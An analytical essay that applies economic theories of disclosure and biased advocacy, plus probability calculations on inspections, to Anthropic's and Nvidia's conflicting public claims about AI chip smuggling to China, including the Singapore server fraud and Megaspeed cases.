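Firms may also investigate in private and publish only if they like the answer. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who does this and has a limited ability to misreport what she finds. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible about the sender's claims and learns everything the sender found. The sender gains when her claims are easier to verify, so a seller that has lost no servers should want outsiders to be able to check. But the result depends on the receiver understanding how far the sender can misreport, and few people outside a cloud company could say which of its logs it could alter without leaving a trace.

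The most useful evidence is often evidence that an innocent firm can produce more easily than a guilty one. Sanchirico uses this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* to model regulation in which the fine depends on the evidence a party presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party has behaved. An operator that still has all its servers can show them to a visitor in an afternoon, while one that has sold them would have to borrow or fake replacements, which is possible but expensive.

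### Opposed advocates

Even if firms can't forge evidence, somebody has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask whether a decision-maker should use one neutral investigator or two partisans. In their model, looking for evidence takes effort, and investigators' rewards depend on the decision taken, not on the information they supply.

An official deciding whether to tighten an export rule, loosen it or leave it alone might ask one investigator to look for evidence on both sides. Paying her according to the decision would work badly, because the official will leave the rule alone both when she finds nothing and when she finds equally good arguments for tightening and loosening. If she earns more when the rule changes, she has a reason to stop after finding evidence for one side, since evidence for the other would cancel it. If she earns more when the rule stays the same,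 she needn't look. Two advocates, one rewarded if the official tightens the rule and the other if the official loosens it, would both have a reason to search.

The later paper *Partisan Advocates* reaches a similar conclusion when rewards can also depend on the information provided. Hiring partisans is still cheaper than hiring impartial experts.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for listening to both Anthropic and Nvidia, since each will fund a search for evidence that the other would ignore. But in the theory the official sets the advocates' rewards, while these companies' rewards come from markets and contracts, which may favor a vivid story over a careful count. The theory also assumes that both sides can search for evidence. Opposition alone won't produce a fair contest if the accuser has to hire investigators across three countries to reconstruct a sale that the seller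 can look up.

Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey study such an imbalance in *Information Gatekeepers*. In their model, two adversaries spend resources on acquiring public information to influence a decision-maker. When information becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more. Subjects in a laboratory test behaved much as predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. This doesn't show that a well-placed seller would make up for a poorly placed accuser, because everything the adversaries learn in the model is public, whereas a seller that counts its customers' servers can keep an unwelcome total to itself.

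Adding firms to a dispute doesn't always produce more evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) starts from two people with different initial beliefs, each of whom expects further evidence to bring the other closer to his own view. A firm that expects another to publish therefore has less reason to pay to publish its own evidence. When disclosure is costly, an extra firm can leave the person judging the evidence worse off. The effect can reverse when hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead. Both situations arise in the chip trade, since publishing a customer file may break a contract and falsifying one may be a crime.

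Advocates also stop being useful where their interests coincide. Suppose that a large American cloud company had unknowingly rented chips to a barred Chinese developer. Neither the cloud company's chip supplier nor a laboratory that depended on the cloud company for computing would want to publicise this. The two might argue about smuggling through Malaysia but both stay silent about this case. If both said that American cloud companies were not serving barred developers, their agreement would be worth little more as evidence than a statement from one of them.

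### Whether people discount enough

All this theory assumes that listeners adjust correctly once they know a speaker has a stake. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this assumption with jars of coins. They assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

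Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value. Some advisers were paid on the same basis, for the accuracy of the estimator's guess. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 when the guess was more than $5 above the true value. For some of this second group, the estimator saw a note in large bold type beneath the adviser's suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

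| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

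Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers' suggestions rose by $4.00, while the gap between the suggestion and the guess grew by only $2.47. The experimenters think some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and others felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

The increases in the suggestions and in the estimators' errors are statistically significant, but the extra discounting isn't, and the fall in earnings from $1.59 to $1.25 is borderline. Another problem is that the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents from the average value, although the individual guesses were further out.

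A follow-up study, which Cain also describes, dealt with this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. The 261 participants stayed in fixed pairs for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested about $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, which tended to improve their guesses. Even so, disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin study.

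Most participants in these experiments were students playing for a few dollars. A licensing official deals with the same companies for years and has staff who can look things up, so the official might judge such statements better. But the official also gets much less feedback, and may never learn how many chips a reseller diverted. In the coin study, the experimenters announced the true value after each of the last three rounds, and the estimators still did no better.

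A number can influence people even after a blunt warning about its source. In an experiment Cain ran with Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to get an artificially high answer from them. The figures strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. Cain also describes a mock trial in which a plaintiff's lawyer asked for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million respectively, although the judge had told jurors that lawyers' recommendations weren't evidence. Readers would do well to write down their own range before seeing a laboratory's estimate of smuggled chips or a chip maker's estimate of lost sales.

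Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments and led to larger payments to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure therefore changes behaviour but doesn't reliably improve advice.

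People also infer too little from silence. In a simple game in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders could choose whether to disclose private information, and they disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was missing, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected more credulous receivers had more reason to keep quiet.

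The reasoning about the ten servers therefore fails in practice, because a firm with three missing can say nothing and some people will assume that none are missing. Firms with only moderately bad news keep quiet as well as those with the worst, so silence is less damning than the theory implies. It is still a bad sign on average, and the experiment suggests that most readers of a company's statement will give silence too little weight unless they deliberately list what the company could have shown and didn't.

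### Statements against interest

A statement against interest harms the commercial or legal position of the person or firm that makes it. It can be strong evidence because firms rarely invent damaging facts about themselves. In the reseller example, the conclusion depended on the 0.02 probability that a server maker would admit to a diversion that hadn't happened. Several things can raise that probability.

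A company may benefit from a statement that looks like an admission. A firm under investigation may accept a version of events that it doesn't quite believe in return for a smaller fine or continued access to chips. A laboratory's warning that Chinese rivals are close behind may worry investors but please officials, so whether it counts as an admission depends on which audience mattered more at the time.

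Candour can also serve a company's interests. When managers give bad news about future earnings, people regard them as more credible, at least in the short term, according to research by Mercer that Cain cites. A company can therefore make a small admission to gain some trust for a larger denial. The admission may be true, but it shouldn't make the denial much more believable.

An admission is strong evidence only if it does real harm to the speaker's interests at the time, and admitting what everyone already believes does little. Huang acknowledged to the Senate that chips leak out, but he did so months after prosecutors had brought the Super Micro case, and he pointed to distant buyers. His words are better evidence than a denial would have been, but much weaker than if a chip maker had reported, before anyone asked, that one of its own direct customers was a front.

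The speaker also needs to know the facts behind the claim, even when the claim embarrasses him. If a server maker's chief executive says that "some of our machines probably end up in China", he may be repeating what he has read in a newspaper.

A firm's acts can be more persuasive than its words because they are harder to take back. If a server maker cuts off a customer that brought in a tenth of its revenue, it probably has some reason to distrust that customer. But the lost revenue doesn't show what the reason was, and it may just have been an unpaid bill. Similarly, a seller that admits to one diverted shipment has given strong evidence about that shipment but not about others, and it may have chosen the one that investigators were about to find.

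## Anthropic's smuggling anecdotes and Nvidia's reply in 2025

Anthropic and Nvidia argued publicly about chip smuggling in the spring of 2025, two weeks before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January, but the Commerce Department gave companies until 15 May to comply and took public comments until the same day, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Anthropic submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 29 April and published a shorter version as a blog post the next day. On 1 May an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should compete and not tell "tall tales", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*.

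In the blog post, Anthropic made three claims about smuggling:

- There were "documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips".
- Smugglers had got round export controls by hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs with live lobsters.
- Chinese firms were still setting up shell companies in third countries "at a rapid pace".

Nearly all the publicity went to Anthropic's anecdotes about chips smuggled in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. HotHardware's *Catch Of The Day* pointed out that Anthropic had given no time period for the hundreds of millions of dollars in smuggled chips, so readers couldn't tell whether the figure covered one year or several.

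The submission's footnotes on smuggling cite press stories and one research report. Anthropic cited none of its own records, which isn't surprising, since an AI laboratory can't track where other people's chips go. The evidence is therefore only as reliable as the original reports.

### The false belly

On 25 November 2022 a customs officer stopped a woman crossing from Macau into Zhuhai, in mainland China. She said she was five or six months pregnant, but the officer thought she looked further along. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022) quotes an official statement that customs found 202 processors and nine smartphones on her. The processors were Intel's and, judging by the photograph, came from its Alder Lake generation. Liu's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* ranked that generation among the best for gaming.

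Alder Lake chips are central processors for ordinary computers, not GPUs, and the American controls of the previous month targeted far more powerful chips. The woman was probably avoiding tax. Guru3D's *Chinese Customs Apprehend Man Smuggling 306 CPUs in Unusual Manner*, which lists her case among several like it, explains that taking processors from Macau or Hong Kong into the mainland is legal in itself. Smugglers use the lane for people with nothing to declare because the mainland charges 13% value-added tax and the two territories charge none.

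Mainland customs officers enforce Chinese tax law and have no duty to enforce American export rules, so their seizures are a poor place to look for evidence that people are breaking those rules.

Anthropic could have seen the problem in its own footnote, which cites a headline from the technology site WCCF Tech containing the words "Intel Alder Lake CPUs". Anthropic correctly wrote that someone had hidden processors in a baby bump, but nothing in the customs account supports calling this a way to circumvent export controls.

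### The lobsters

The lobster case comes from a Hong Kong Customs (2023) press release of 29 April 2023, which announced that officers had stopped a private car the day before as it left the territory by the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The car was supposed to be empty, but officers found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot, none of them listed on a cargo manifest. They arrested the driver and his passenger. Customs valued the goods at about 600,000 Hong Kong dollars, or roughly US$77,000.

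The release doesn't name the card model, but PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* reports that it was the Nvidia Quadro K2200, which came out in 2014 and was selling for $160.

That identification seems to rest on a photograph, but it can also be checked against the customs valuation. Anthropic's submission prices 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or some $23,500 each. Even if the cards had accounted for the whole customs valuation, they would have been worth only about US$1,100 each. In October 2023 Hong Kong Customs valued another 194 kilograms of lobsters at HK$240,000, and at that rate the April lobsters made up more than half of the total, leaving about US$460 for each card. Unless customs got the value badly wrong, these weren't the chips that the American controls were meant to keep out of China.

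The lobsters don't seem to have been there to hide the cards either, since they were contraband themselves and would have made poor cover. Lo's *900kg of live lobsters among HK$10 million haul seized* describes a high-speed chase at sea after a boat full of lobsters, a month after Hong Kong's new customs chief had made lobster smuggling a national security issue.

The car's destination is also unclear. PC Gamer guessed Macau, while Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* repeats a guess that it was mainland China.

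### The cases involving more money

The submission also describes a South Korean company that sent 53,000 "banned American chips", worth $12 million, to China between August 2020 and August 2023. That is about $226 a chip, or roughly 1% of the price Anthropic gives for an H100. The shipments began more than two years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Some other American restriction may have applied to these chips, but at that average price, few could have been suitable for training large AI models.

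The most relevant case is from Singapore, where, Anthropic wrote, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had alarmed American investors in January 2025.

Singapore prosecutors charged three men with defrauding Dell and Super Micro by misrepresenting where servers would end up, and told a court that the transactions came to $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Singapore's media, not the prosecutors, linked the case to DeepSeek.

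K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, had been even more careful. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said the servers went on to Malaysia, but he didn't know for certain whether they stayed there. He offered only an assessment that they "may contain Nvidia chips". Asked about China and DeepSeek, he said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had left Malaysia, but he declined to speculate.

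Anthropic attributed to prosecutors information that had come from the press. This mistake matters more than the lobster anecdote because the Singapore case is Anthropic's main support for its claim about hundreds of millions of dollars. The case is still the best evidence in the submission, since it involved servers and a large sum, and the investigators could demand documents and had already carried out raids.

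Singapore also had an interest, which Shanmugam acknowledged when he spoke of protecting the country's reputation. That concern gave him little reason to invent a fraud at home, so his statement that declarations made in Singapore "may not have been accurate" deserves some weight, although he stressed that his information was very preliminary. His reminder that the servers had gone "to a country other than China" was more convenient for Singapore and did not show where they ended up.

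Anthropic cited a January 2025 story in The Information, a technology news outlet, for the claim that several smuggling operations regularly did deals worth more than $100 million. That story and the Singapore case gave its claim about value a reasonable basis, but "documented" was a strong word for a news story and a set of untested charges.

Anthropic supported its claim about shell companies with a report on American sanctions lists by the research firm Rhodium Group. Anthropic didn't say in either the post or the submission how many such companies there were or how quickly new ones appeared, so readers couldn't check the "rapid pace".

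The Singapore case later showed how a front company might work. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four firms, including Luxuriate Your Life, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. They accuse a man named Li Ming of falsely telling Super Micro that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep the servers and lease them out. They also accuse three executives of the other firms, known as the Aperia Group, of lying to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers. Aperia's former chief executive and its companies say they will contest every charge, The Straits Times reports. Prosecutors charged a fifth person that November, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. The fraud charges in these reports concern what buyers told suppliers and include no allegation that DeepSeek received the servers.

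### What Nvidia's reply covered

Nvidia's spokesperson ridiculed the idea that anyone smuggles "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in baby bumps or next to lobsters. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*.

Nvidia was denying something slightly different from what Anthropic had said. Its point about size is fair for the most powerful equipment. Combs compares Nvidia's Blackwell system to a car, and it is far too large to carry through customs under a dress. But Anthropic had written about processors and GPUs, which can be much smaller. Club386's *Core blimey! Smuggler straps 306 CPUs in girdle* puts one Intel desktop processor at 29 grams, so 202 of them would weigh about six kilograms.

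Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* made much the same criticism at the time. It conceded that Nvidia might have a point about scale, because the smugglers had carried small processors and ordinary graphics cards, not the large server systems used to train leading models.

Nvidia was wrong to call the stories "tall tales" if it meant that Anthropic had made them up, since two customs services had announced the seizures. If it meant that Anthropic had exaggerated their importance to AI, it was right but gave a bad reason. The stories were weak because one haul consisted of Intel desktop chips and the other of cheap graphics cards, apparently nine years old.

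Nvidia could recognise its own card better than almost anyone, and identifying it would have been a much stronger reply. But that would have meant accepting that the seizures took place, and it might have prompted questions about what was in the Singapore servers. It's also possible that the spokesperson hadn't looked up the cases.

Nvidia's statement doesn't address the value of the smuggled chips or the shell companies. Its argument about weight doesn't rebut either claim, because a smuggler with false papers can send heavy equipment as ordinary freight, as apparently happened with the Singapore servers. If anything, the size of a modern server makes a front company more useful to a smuggler and a car boot less useful. Nvidia could therefore have been right to doubt the baby bump story while hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of its chips were going to China.

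Nvidia's silence on these points is only weak evidence that it had no answer, because it was giving a short comment to a broadcaster while the Singapore case was before the courts. Its broader denials of diversion came later.

Anthropic also changed the subject. In its answer to Fortune, which Nolan quotes, it said it stood by its submission and referred to "the well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes", but it didn't mention its anecdotes about baby bumps and lobsters.

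### What an anecdote can say about quantity

One confirmed case is enough to show that a method exists. The two seizures show that people carry undeclared electronics across these borders. Someone presumably could carry a controlled GPU the same way, though neither seizure is evidence that anyone has.

Estimating total smuggling from seizures requires knowing what share of smuggled cards customs officers catch. The 70 cards seized on the Hong Kong bridge imply a total of 700 if officers find one in ten, but 70,000 if they find one in a thousand. The customs release gives no basis for choosing between those figures. Tom's Hardware called the known cases "probably just the tip of the iceberg", which may be true but is a guess.

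Newspapers also pick stories because they are strange. The technology press widely covered the lobster case because of the lobsters. The Singapore transactions were worth about 5,000 times as much as everything in that car, but the alleged method, a false statement about who would use some servers, made a duller story. Readers who judged smuggling by its most famous examples would have misjudged the methods and greatly underestimated the money involved.

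At Anthropic's price, $390 million would buy about 16,600 H100s. Carrying them across the bridge at 70 per car would take nearly 240 trips. A smuggler could do this, but it would be easier to ship them through a freight company with false paperwork.

Another figure in circulation that spring was Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, which was 18% in the financial year the company had just reported, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. That is a large share for a small country, but in February 2025 a Singapore minister told Parliament that the Nvidia products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, The Business Times reports. Customers were paying through Singapore for goods delivered elsewhere. Some of those goods may have gone to China illegally, but the 18% figure doesn't measure how many.

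### What each firm wanted from the rule

Anthropic wanted the Diffusion Rule to apply from 15 May with no pause, even if the administration meant to change it later. It argued that any delay would give Chinese firms longer to stockpile chips. It also wanted more money for the Commerce Department's enforcement staff and a lower limit on the orders that could go to middle-tier countries without review. It suggested that a government committee choose the new limit and did not propose a figure itself.

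Nvidia wanted significant changes before the rule applied. According to Nolan, Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that without them the company would be "forced to similarly retreat from the rest of the world", as it was already being pushed out of China, and that its Chinese competitor Huawei was stepping in.

The two anecdotes had no bearing on any of this. A licensing rule for large GPU orders would not have stopped a woman from leaving Macau with Intel processors, and Anthropic wasn't asking for more searches at the Macau border. The Singapore case was relevant because Singapore was in the middle tier, where an order for fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, needed no review and didn't count towards the country's cap. Ten front companies, each ordering just under the limit, could have bought roughly $390 million worth of chips.

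If the allegations are true, they support Anthropic's request for a lower limit. They also give reason to doubt that the rule, as written, would have stopped the kind of scheme Anthropic cited in its defence.

The administration announced days before 15 May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so Nvidia, not Anthropic, got the outcome it wanted. There is little reason to think the "tall tales" remark caused this, since Nvidia and Microsoft had been lobbying for months and Trump was already reported to be considering revisions by the time of the exchange.

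### What an analyst could have concluded that week

By the end of that week, an analyst who had followed Anthropic's footnotes could be almost certain that both seizures happened and nearly as sure that neither involved a controlled AI chip. The Singapore charges gave good reason to suspect that someone had lied to Dell and Super Micro about where their servers were going. Some of those servers plausibly held controlled Nvidia chips and had gone on to China, but no official had said so. Nobody could have calculated the total amount of smuggling from this evidence.

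The exchange gave readers little reason to change their view of how much smuggling there was. Anthropic would have gained from tighter rules and was repeating public reports, so its claims added no new evidence. Nvidia, which would have gained from looser rules, had disputed only the baby bumps and lobsters. Someone who had read The Information in January and the Singapore court reports in March should have held about the same view on 2 May as on 28 April. Other readers could have learned a good deal from Anthropic's footnotes, which relied on the work of reporters and prosecutors.

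The lobster cards were obsolete, but that did not show that AI chip smuggling was a myth. Anthropic's poor examples would count against its general claim if it had been able to see the whole trade and had picked the best evidence. It had only searched the press, and it gave a much better case a few lines later. The errors were a good reason to check its sources in future, particularly where it described prosecutors' allegations.

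The Super Micro indictment of March 2026, which involves an alleged $2.5 billion, has since made Anthropic's general claim look stronger, but it can't be used to judge what people knew in May 2025. That week, analysts most needed a record of where the Singapore servers had gone after Malaysia. Shanmugam had asked the American and Malaysian governments for information two months earlier, and neither company's statement added any.

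## When the seller says it has found no evidence of diversion

Later in May 2025 Huang went well beyond the "tall tales" remark and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia has denied diversion many times since, in varying words. The wording matters, because a seller that denies diversion may mean any of these:

- "We looked and found none." This reports a search, so its value depends on how likely the search was to succeed.
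- "We have received no credible report." A firm can truthfully say this without having looked at all, and it decides for itself which reports are credible.
- "There is none." This covers every chip the firm has sold, wherever the chip is now. A chip maker's records become patchy after the first sale, so it can't know this. The claim is best read as one of the weaker ones with the qualification left off.

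Huang's remark could have meant that Nvidia had searched, or only that nobody had convinced it.

### How much a clean inspection proves

Suppose a reader puts the chance that an operator has diverted chips at 50%, and the seller's inspectors visit and find nothing wrong. Let d be the chance that the visit would have caught any diversion. A guilty operator then passes with probability 1 − d. An honest one always passes, if the inspectors never raise false alarms. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is therefore 1 − d, and from even odds the formula becomes:

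probability of diversion = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If the probability of diversion is 50% before an inspection, finding nothing lowers it to 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%, when the inspection would catch diversion 30% of the time. It falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, when the inspection would catch diversion 90% of the time. The seller could truthfully say after either inspection that it had found no evidence of diversion.

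| Chance that the search would catch diversion | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

The 10% row also roughly applies to the statement "we have received no credible report". If someone would tip off the seller in one out of ten cases of diversion, hearing nothing lowers a 50% probability of diversion to 47%. Even one in ten may be too high, since the people who know most about a diverted server are usually the ones who made money from it.

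Repeated visits help if the reasons each one might miss diversion are unrelated. If four visits each have a 30% chance of detecting diversion and all find nothing, the probability of diversion falls to about 19%. But if the operator shows visitors the same hall every time, the later visits add no information, and the probability stays at 41%, where it was after the first visit.

The value of d also depends on the allegation. Staff who count the machines in a hall might have a 90% chance of noticing that a tenth of the machines were missing, but they would have almost no chance of noticing that a Chinese company was using the remaining ones over a network.

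A seller has some control over d, because it decides how hard to look. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Semafor reporting that Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it couldn't meet the Chip Security Act's proposed requirement that chip makers be able to locate their chips. Nvidia said this would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool. In January 2026, by the same account, its general counsel, Tim Teter, objected to a condition on H200 sales that would have made chip sellers find out who their cloud customers were before shipping. Nvidia also wanted to raise the threshold for vetting buyers from purchases of a few thousand chips to tens of thousands.

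Nvidia introduced its optional location software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is a small share of what Nvidia sells. Its data-centre revenue was roughly $90 billion in one quarter of 2026. Even if only half of that came from GPUs, at $45,000 each, Nvidia would have sold a million of them in those three months.

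None of this proves that Nvidia preferred not to know. An optional tool is much easier to build than one that a hostile owner can't fool, and Nvidia may have doubted that it could build the second kind. But a firm that has argued against stronger checks can't expect people to trust its clean results as much as they would trust results from those checks.

### Nvidia's denials in order

- April 2025. After a House committee opened an investigation into its sales, Nvidia said that products billed to Singapore went to other places, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter' a day after*. Nvidia's shipping records could support this for the first delivery, but not for later resales.
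- May 2025. Huang's "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" had no limit of place, product or customer. In December 2026 he testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. An investigation isn't evidence of diversion, but listeners would have wanted to know about it.
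- November 2025. Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, Engadget reports. This implied that the company had looked. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier.
- December 2025. The Information reported that smugglers had set up data centres abroad, let inspectors see them, then taken them apart and sent the servers to China for DeepSeek's use. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of this and had received no tips about it. It called the idea far-fetched and said that it followed up every tip.
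- October 2026. Nvidia's position was that the Megaspeed allegations had been "debunked" and every chip counted.
- 1 December 2026. Huang told House members that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". He also believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". The full statement is in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.
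- 3 December 2026. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," Huang told the Senate Banking Committee. He added that he had seen recent reports raising more questions and wanted to get to the bottom of them, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

The December 2025 reply is a "no credible report" reply. It is particularly weak evidence against that allegation because the alleged method was designed to pass inspections. If the method had worked, Nvidia would have visited a full data centre, found nothing wrong and received no tip.

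In about two months, Nvidia's position on Megaspeed changed from "debunked" to a description of what Huang used to believe. A false statement had become riskier because he was now testifying to Congress. Lawyers limit almost any testimony to what their client can defend, so the change doesn't show that the October claim was false. But it suggests that Nvidia had less support for that claim than its wording implied, and that the December version is the more reliable one.

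Even the December version is weak evidence about Megaspeed. If Nvidia never believed that a customer was diverting chips, it may have checked its customers carefully or it may have asked few questions. In the same Senate testimony, Huang said that the company now saw more clearly "the methods China and others might employ to obtain restricted technology", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). This is partly an admission that Nvidia used to be less able to spot those methods, which lowers d for its earlier searches and so the weight of its earlier denials. The admission is also convenient for Nvidia, because an exporter's liability can depend on what it knew.

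### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia and became an official Nvidia cloud partner. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Megaspeed's relationship with the Chinese technology company Alibaba helped it gain that status. In 2024 Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year.

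Borrowing from a Chinese-owned lender could give the lender a claim on the borrower's servers. The loan itself isn't diversion, but a seller that checked this customer thoroughly would have wanted to know about it.

The official account of the case comes from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* set out its timeline:

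- Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singapore police also carried out a check at Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

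The joint statement announces no charges. It promises to pursue Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but does not identify the rules or products at issue.

The departments are interested sources too. Critics had spent days asking why Commerce hadn't acted sooner, and the statement praises Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for his department's work. The order in which the statement presents events suggests that the request for records prompted Nvidia to stop selling.

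Huang gave the Senate a different explanation, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. He said Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence to support the diversion claims, but some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation. Teter stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of those boxes.

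The two explanations are compatible, and each suits the party that gave it. Commerce would like credit for the cut-off, and Nvidia would like the cut-off to show that its own checks worked. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation matters more.

Huang's account of the boxes is also second-hand. Engadget reports that he testified he had learned the details of Teter's decision only that week. Teter had spoken to two House committees behind closed doors the day before. According to Business Today's *Nvidia legal chief says Jensen Huang weighed China role for Alice Huang*, lawmakers who were there said Teter contradicted Huang's claim that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks.

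Huang had a personal stake in the answers. He had resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid reports of a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and had returned to the job only ten days before he testified to the Senate.

The House committees' Republican chairmen were scathing about the testimony they had heard in private. KIOS reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company. If his impression is right, Nvidia's failure to find diversion is weaker evidence than the same result from a company with serious controls, but the public couldn't hear the testimony he was describing.

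### The boxes that Nvidia's team could not open

An inspector can't tell from a closed box whether the server is still inside. Suppose a warehouse has 100 boxes, and a guilty operator would have removed the servers from ten of them. If he is guilty and the inspector opens ten boxes at random, she has about a 67% chance of finding at least one without a server. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance he was guilty, finding a server in all ten would lower that to about 25%. But if the operator picks the ten boxes, he will offer full ones whether or not he is guilty, so her estimate should stay at 50%.

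On Huang's account, though, Megaspeed's apparent unwillingness was itself a finding. Suppose half of guilty operators and a tenth of honest ones would refuse to open some boxes. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the rest of the visit had a 30% chance of catching diversion and found none, the combined ratio is 5 × 0.7, or 3.5, which raises the probability of diversion from 50% to 78%. The visit would have made diversion look more likely, even though the team could truthfully report finding no evidence of it.

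These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on how often honest operators refuse. An honest operator might refuse because it has to protect a customer's confidentiality, or because its supplier insists on unpacking the equipment itself. If three in ten honest operators would refuse, the probability rises only to 54%. Nvidia's staff visit many data centres and must have some idea of the real rate. Their estimate of it would be more useful than their opinion of Megaspeed.

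No public account establishes whether anyone later opened the boxes. American agents and Singapore police had a better chance than Nvidia of getting them opened, because they visited in the same month and had legal powers that a supplier lacks.

### What it would take to count every chip

A claim to have counted every chip is only as reliable as the total the count is checked against, although it sounds much stronger than a report of a clean visit because it implies that the count matched a total. If a seller's list shows 90 servers and its staff find 90, the count matches even if the customer bought another 50 through a distributor that isn't on the list.

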